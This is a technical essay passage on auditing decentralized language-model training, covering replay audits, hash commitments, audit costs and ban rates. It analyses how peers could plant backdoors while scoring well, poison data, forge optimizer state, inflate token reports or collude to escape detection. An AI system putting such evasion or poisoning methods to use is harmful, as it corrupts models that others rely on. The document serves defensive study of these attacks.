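In July 2025, Prime Intellect used a newer version of TOPLOC to generate a dataset of four million answers on 1,253 GPUs, without training a model. The company split large models into stages on different machines. If an answer failed, validators replayed it stage by stage and penalised the first machine with a wrong result, so honest machines at later stages were not penalised. The new version also makes the random choice of tokens reproducible, which should expose handwritten text.

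Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) gives a false positive rate of 0.000925% per answer, or 37 wrongful penalties. The rate per participant was much higher. The 92 largest nodes had eight GPUs each and the other nodes had 517 GPUs between them, so there were at most 609 nodes. If the 37 penalties all hit different nodes, at least 6% of participants received one. The release does not explain how the company recognised these penalties as mistakes, or how many real cheats it caught.

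### Psyche and Gensyn

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche as a network that lets anyone take part in training, coordinated through the Solana blockchain, although the Consilience run admitted only approved contributors. LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* explains that some peers act as witnesses, using a Bloom filter (a compact summary of a list) to confirm which results they have received. This shows that a result arrived, but not that it is correct. The design also calls for selected peers to repeat others' training, but the developers were still looking for a way to measure how similar two honest results should be. Without one, they have no firm basis for penalties.

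Verde, from the company Gensyn, is the most rigorous method in theory. It narrows a dispute to one operation, and Arun and colleagues designed it for a planned market where anyone could sell computing power. By August 2026, Gensyn's documentation covered developer tools and an archive of paused test products, and Verde was apparently not protecting any open training run. One of the tools is useful for inference because it makes a model's answers exactly reproducible on different machines and issues a receipt that anyone can check.

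### Useful work and hidden harm

Gauntlet tests whether an update improves the model on ordinary text, and TOPLOC tests which model processed an answer. Both can catch a free-rider, but they can miss a peer that does useful work and also plants a backdoor. In Templar-1B, such a peer could have trained on its assigned text, mixed in some poisoned examples and still earned a good score. Its update would have made up a fifteenth of the average in every round in which it stayed among the top-scoring peers. Lycklama and colleagues' backdoors for rare inputs worked with a smaller share, although on small image classifiers.

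Good benchmark results do not rule out a backdoor. Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text. The volunteers' work was therefore useful on the whole. But Hu and colleagues' poisoned model did as well on general tests as its clean counterpart. If a backdoor passes every check, the chance of detecting it (p in the deposit formula) is zero, and no deposit is large enough to deter the attacker.

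## What full accountability would cost and whom it would catch

None of the runs described so far combined BTARD's random audits with PeerReview's lasting logs and Verde's search for a disputed operation. The costs given here for such a combination are therefore an estimate, which applies measurements from separate systems to one imagined run. In that run, 64 peers, 16 of them faulty, pre-train a language model with 8 billion parameters on public data for 100,000 steps. Each peer has eight GPUs of the same type and follows these rules:

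1. Batches, signed hashes of the 64 gradient slices, centered clipping and randomly drawn validators work as in BTARD.
2. If a validator reports a mismatch, a referee settles the dispute as in Verde.
3. A peer that ignores a challenge remains suspected until it answers, as in PeerReview.
4. Every 1,000 steps, the peers sign a hash of the full training state and store a copy.

### Hashing and storage

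*Covenant-72B* cites an earlier test in which peers with eight H200 GPUs each took about 4.5 minutes to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 30 steps. That is about 9 seconds per step, so 100,000 steps would take about 10.4 days, excluding communication and any checks.

Arun and colleagues hashed the weights (32 GB) and the state of the Adam optimizer (64 GB) in 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip, a speed of 6.4 GB per second. At that speed, hashing a gradient with two bytes per number, which takes up 16 GB, takes 2.5 seconds. The peer must also check the slices it receives for combining and the combined slices that come back. Each set totals about 16 GB, which brings the hashing to 7.5 seconds per step.

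A processor of this speed can just keep up with 9-second steps, but the GPUs would have to wait for some of the hashes, because a sender must commit to all its slices before sending any. Hashing several slices at once on different processor cores should remove most of this wait, which the estimate leaves out. If none of the hashing overlapped with other work, it would nearly double the length of a step and cost far more than the audits.

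Checkpoints add little overhead. Hashing one takes 15 seconds every two and a half hours and can run in the background. The run produces 100 checkpoints of 96 GB each, or 9.6 TB. Since all honest peers have the same weights and optimizer state after each step, the group can store three copies of each checkpoint instead of 64. Spread over all the peers, these copies take up 450 GB per peer. The hashes of the gradient slices take up even less, at 64 × 64 × 32 bytes per step, or 13 GB for the whole run.

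### What the audits cost

Comparing hashes requires reproducible arithmetic, which slows computation. For identical GPUs, the estimate uses the 8.2% slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on H100s, on the assumption that H200s slow down by the same amount.

Peers with different GPUs would need something like RepOps. Arun and colleagues found that it made LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model take 126% longer. They could not measure full training because the model did not fit in their GPUs' memory in 32-bit format. The column for mixed GPUs is therefore a rougher guess, and it also assumes a version of RepOps that works across several GPUs.

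With m validators, the chance that an honest one checks a given attacker at a given step is m/64 × 48/64, by BTARD's formula.

| Validators per step | Computing power spent on replay | Left for training, identical GPUs | Left for training, mixed GPUs | Chance of catching one bad step | Average number of bad steps before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 91% | 44% | 1.2% | 85 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 90% | 43% | 2.3% | 43 |
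| 4 | 6.3% | 87% | 41% | 4.7% | 21 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 81% | 39% | 9.4% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 69% | 33% | 18.8% | 5 |

For example, four validators leave 60 of 64 peers to compute gradients, and each gradient takes 1.082 times as long. Training therefore gets 60/64 ÷ 1.082 = 87% of the group's computing power, and the run takes 12 days instead of 10.4. With mixed GPUs it takes 25 days, and nearly all of the increase comes from the slower arithmetic. A group that can choose its members would save more time by requiring one type of GPU than by cutting back on audits.

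A peer that cheats at every step lasts 21 steps on average, or about three and a half minutes. If all 16 attackers cheat at every step, the last is banned after about 70 steps, or 11 minutes. This assumes a constant chance of detection, although each ban should raise it.

The 64-machine experiment by Gorbunov and colleagues, which also had four validators, allows a rough test of this assumption. With 31 attackers, the last ban should come after about 125 steps on average if the odds are constant, and after about 50 if they improve with every ban. The actual bans took 100 to 150 steps. There were only two runs, but they suggest constant odds are the safer assumption.

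Full replay takes far more computation. By PeerReview's formula, a group of 64 peers with 16 faulty ones needs eight witnesses per peer to ensure a less than one in a thousand chance that any peer has only faulty witnesses. Each peer then computes nine gradients for every one that goes into the model. With reproducible arithmetic on identical GPUs, the run takes 101 days, and the 64 peers train no faster than six or seven unaudited ones. They catch almost every wrong update, even if an attacker sends only one. Random audits with four validators miss a single bad update 95% of the time.

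Disputes add little to the total. Even under BTARD's original rule, where every peer checks every accusation, one false accusation from each of the 16 attackers would add only about 16 steps to 100,000. The referee is more useful when a single audit covers many steps.

### When peers synchronize less often

The design so far assumes fast connections. Each peer sends about 32 GB per step, half of it slices of its own gradient and half copies of the slice it combined. This takes 2.6 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but more than four minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Prime Intellect makes the same calculation for a model with 1 billion parameters, where sending a gradient once takes 16 seconds, and considers having peers synchronize only every 500 steps.

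In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each peer starts from the shared model, trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, and sends the total change in its weights. The group averages these changes and treats the average as a gradient for a second, outer optimizer, which updates the shared model.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) puts the usual number of local steps in the hundreds, but recent large runs have used fewer. *Covenant-72B* gives the following times for three of them. The last column applies the odds for four validators among 64 peers to rounds of that length, although none of these runs was audited this way.

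| Run | Local steps | Computing per round | Communication per round | Average time before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test, 8 billion parameters | 30 | 4.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | 30 | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 7.5 hours |
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | 100 | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 16.5 hours |

With 500 steps per round, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 75 minutes of computing per round, and the average time before a ban would exceed a day. Consilience, by contrast, used an optimizer that synchronizes after every step.

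An audit now has to repeat all the local steps, because each one starts from the result of the last. The validator skips a whole round of its own training to do this, so the share of computing power spent on audits does not change. An attacker still gets 21 bad updates into the model on average, but each can now contain the changes from 30 or 100 steps. The honest peers then train on the result for a whole round before the next draw.

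Local steps also give each peer its own optimizer state. When peers synchronize at every step, they can all feed the same combined gradient into Adam and get the same running averages. In DiLoCo, each peer computes separate averages, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that peers keep them from round to round instead of resetting them. A validator that starts from the shared model alone will therefore get the wrong result, even if it repeats every step correctly.

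The peer must commit to this state at the end of each round, or it could invent one afterwards to justify its update. At each step, Adam moves a parameter by roughly

η · m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m the running average of recent gradients and v the running average of their squares. A peer that can choose m freely can justify many different updates. In Covenant-72B's settings, m shrinks by a tenth at each step, so a false starting value would almost disappear within a round of 30 steps. By then it would have pushed the parameter by nearly nine times its original size. An audit therefore has to compare both the update and the state at the end of the round with the peer's commitments.

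Hashing Adam's 64 GB of state takes about 10 seconds per round, but uploading it to a validator would take 78 minutes at the 8-billion-parameter test's limit of 110 megabits per second. Four validators would audit each of the 64 peers every 16 rounds on average, or every 75 minutes, so the audit uploads alone would use up a peer's whole upload capacity.

A group could reset the optimizer at the start of each round, which would probably slow learning but would let validators start from the shared model again. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, has local state that is harder to reset. Each peer sends only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update and adds the rest to an error-feedback buffer, which carries 95% of its contents into the next round. A false entry in this buffer could influence updates many rounds later, so the peer has to commit to the buffer as well.

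Disputes also take more work to resolve, because under BTARD's rule every peer would need the accused peer's state and several minutes to repeat the round. With Verde's search, only the accuser and the accused have to repeat it.

Two newer methods would need more detailed logs. *AutoLoCo* (2026) changes the number of local steps from round to round, so the log would have to record the number for each round. In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), machines do not wait for each other. A central synchronizer merges parts of the model from whichever machines send them in time, then sends the merged parts back while training continues. To replay one machine's work, an auditor would need to know between which local steps each merged part arrived.

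The synchronizer also gives each machine a weight of

tokens × (tokens / steps)

based on the machine's own report of how many tokens it has processed. A peer that reported twice the true number would count four times as much. This is harmless inside Google's data centres, where one company runs every machine, but an open group would have to check the reports against the batches it assigned.

### Eight faults and what detects them

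The table compares aggregation, screening and replay for eight faults. Replay means random audits during training unless the entry mentions a later one.

| Fault | Does aggregation limit the harm? | Does screening raise suspicion? | Does replay give proof? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if it covers a corrupted step | The validator's hardware works |
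| Free-rider | Yes | Often | Yes | The group assigns the batches |
| Loud saboteur | Yes | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Most peers are honest |
| Single well-timed bad update | Partly | Sometimes | Rarely at the time, almost always later | The group keeps the evidence and has a reason to look |
| Slow poisoner | Partly | Rarely | Yes, after enough bad steps | Replay is exact to the last bit |
| Pipeline peer that alters its own layers | No | Rarely | Yes | The log contains the peer's inputs and weights |
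| Peer with poisoned private data | Only if its updates stand out | Sometimes | No | Somebody may inspect the data |
| Colluding majority | No | No | Yes, for every honest peer that checks | Honest peers can leave and continue alone |

Faulty chips should be rare in this run if the peers are well-managed data centres. The 512 GPUs run for about 148,000 GPU-hours, and at ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, the chance of any incident is about 8%. If a chip corrupts one step in a thousand, the group needs an average of 21,000 steps, or more than two days, to catch it. Banning the chip's owner would be correct under the rules but harsh if the owner is honest, so the group might let the peer return with new hardware.

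A free-rider that skips all its work is caught after three and a half minutes. One that skips only an occasional step lasts longer, but gets away with only about 21 skipped steps on average. Under the deposit formula, cheating loses money if the deposit is more than 20 times the pay for one step.

The slow poisoner adds a small error to its true gradient and keeps the result within the spread of honest updates, where it is hard to detect through aggregation or screening. Comparing hashes exposes it as easily as it exposes a saboteur that sends noise. The chance of catching it is 38% after 10 bad steps and 99% after 100. This advantage disappears if the group accepts small differences between machines. Exact arithmetic adds substantial overhead on mixed hardware, but without it the comparison is another kind of screening rather than proof.

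The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted in a pipeline hardly changed the loss, so of the three defences, only replay is likely to find layers altered this way. The imagined run uses public data, so it has no private data to poison, but replay would also miss any poison planted in the public data beforehand.

If 48 of the 64 peers collude, the chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker falls to 1.6% per step, so each attacker lasts 64 steps on average. The honest peers would still get valid proof, since a referee's result does not depend on votes, but they could not make the majority accept it. They would have to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and continue with a quarter of the computing power.

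The design therefore has to prevent an attacker from gaining a majority of identities with little computation. The admission rule of Gorbunov and colleagues bans a newcomer for a single missing or wrong gradient. Suppose the trial requires ten approved gradients and an attacker divides one machine's time equally between two names. Each name then computes only half its gradients and has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing all ten checks, so the attacker does better with one name. In their image-classifier tests, a trial lasting 1% of the run would have given the model enough time to recover from attacks by about a fifth of the peers. Here, 1% is 1,000 steps, or less than three hours of honest work for each new identity.

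### Replaying a suspicious period

With a lasting log, the group could combine BTARD's random audits during training with the on-demand audits of Haeberlen and colleagues. It could then replay in full any period that later looks suspicious, for example because of a jump in the loss, a high score from a screening method, or a backdoor traced to certain rounds using influence scores.

Suppose an auditor suspects one peer's work between steps 41,000 and 42,000. To check that peer's gradient at step 41,300, the auditor needs the model as it was at that step. The auditor can rebuild it by loading the checkpoint from step 41,000 and applying the next 300 combined updates, if somebody has stored them.

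Without the combined updates, the auditor would have to recompute all 64 gradients for every step. At the first wrong gradient, the auditor's model would diverge from the real one, and from then on nobody's hashes would match. The replay would expose the first culprit after a checkpoint but could not check anyone else until the next checkpoint.

Each combined update takes up 16 GB, so keeping all 100,000 requires 1.6 petabytes. With two copies spread over the group, each peer stores 50 TB. This is too much for most volunteers but a modest addition to a server with eight H200s.

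Replaying one suspect's 1,000 steps takes a single peer 2.7 hours. Once the models are available, the steps can run in any order, so 64 peers could share the work and finish in less than three minutes. Fetching the updates takes longer, up to about 20 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Since a quarter of the peers may be faulty and report no problems, the group should have three peers check each step. All three would be faulty in 1.6% of cases, and the whole replay would take about half an hour.

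If the group suspects a particular period of training but no particular peer, it can replay everyone's work from that period. Checking every gradient in 1,000 steps once takes all 64 peers 2.7 hours, or 1% of the run. Three checks take about eight hours and raise the chance of exposing an attacker that sent one bad update in that period from 4.7% to more than 98%. To get close to that rate during training, the group would need two validators for every peer at every step. They would catch a single bad update 94% of the time but leave only a third of the group's computing power for training.

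Groups that synchronize less often can store updates more easily. SparseLoCo compresses each update by a factor of 146, to about 220 MB for an 8-billion-parameter model. With one round every 30 steps, 64 peers produce 47 TB of updates over 100,000 steps, or 730 GB per peer. Anyone with these updates can rebuild the shared model as it was at any round.

The peers' local states are harder to keep. Adam's averages and the error-feedback buffer take up about 96 GB per peer if both are in 32-bit format. Saving them every 100 rounds would add 3.2 TB per peer over the run. An auditor may have to repeat up to 100 rounds, or eight hours of work, to reach the one in question. A guilty peer could also delete its saved states. The others would then have no proof, but could treat it as suspected while the states were missing.

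If the group finds a bad update in a later replay, it can punish the sender only if the sender still has something to lose. The group would have to hold deposits for as long as it keeps the updates, because a peer that has withdrawn its deposit and left can ignore any penalty.
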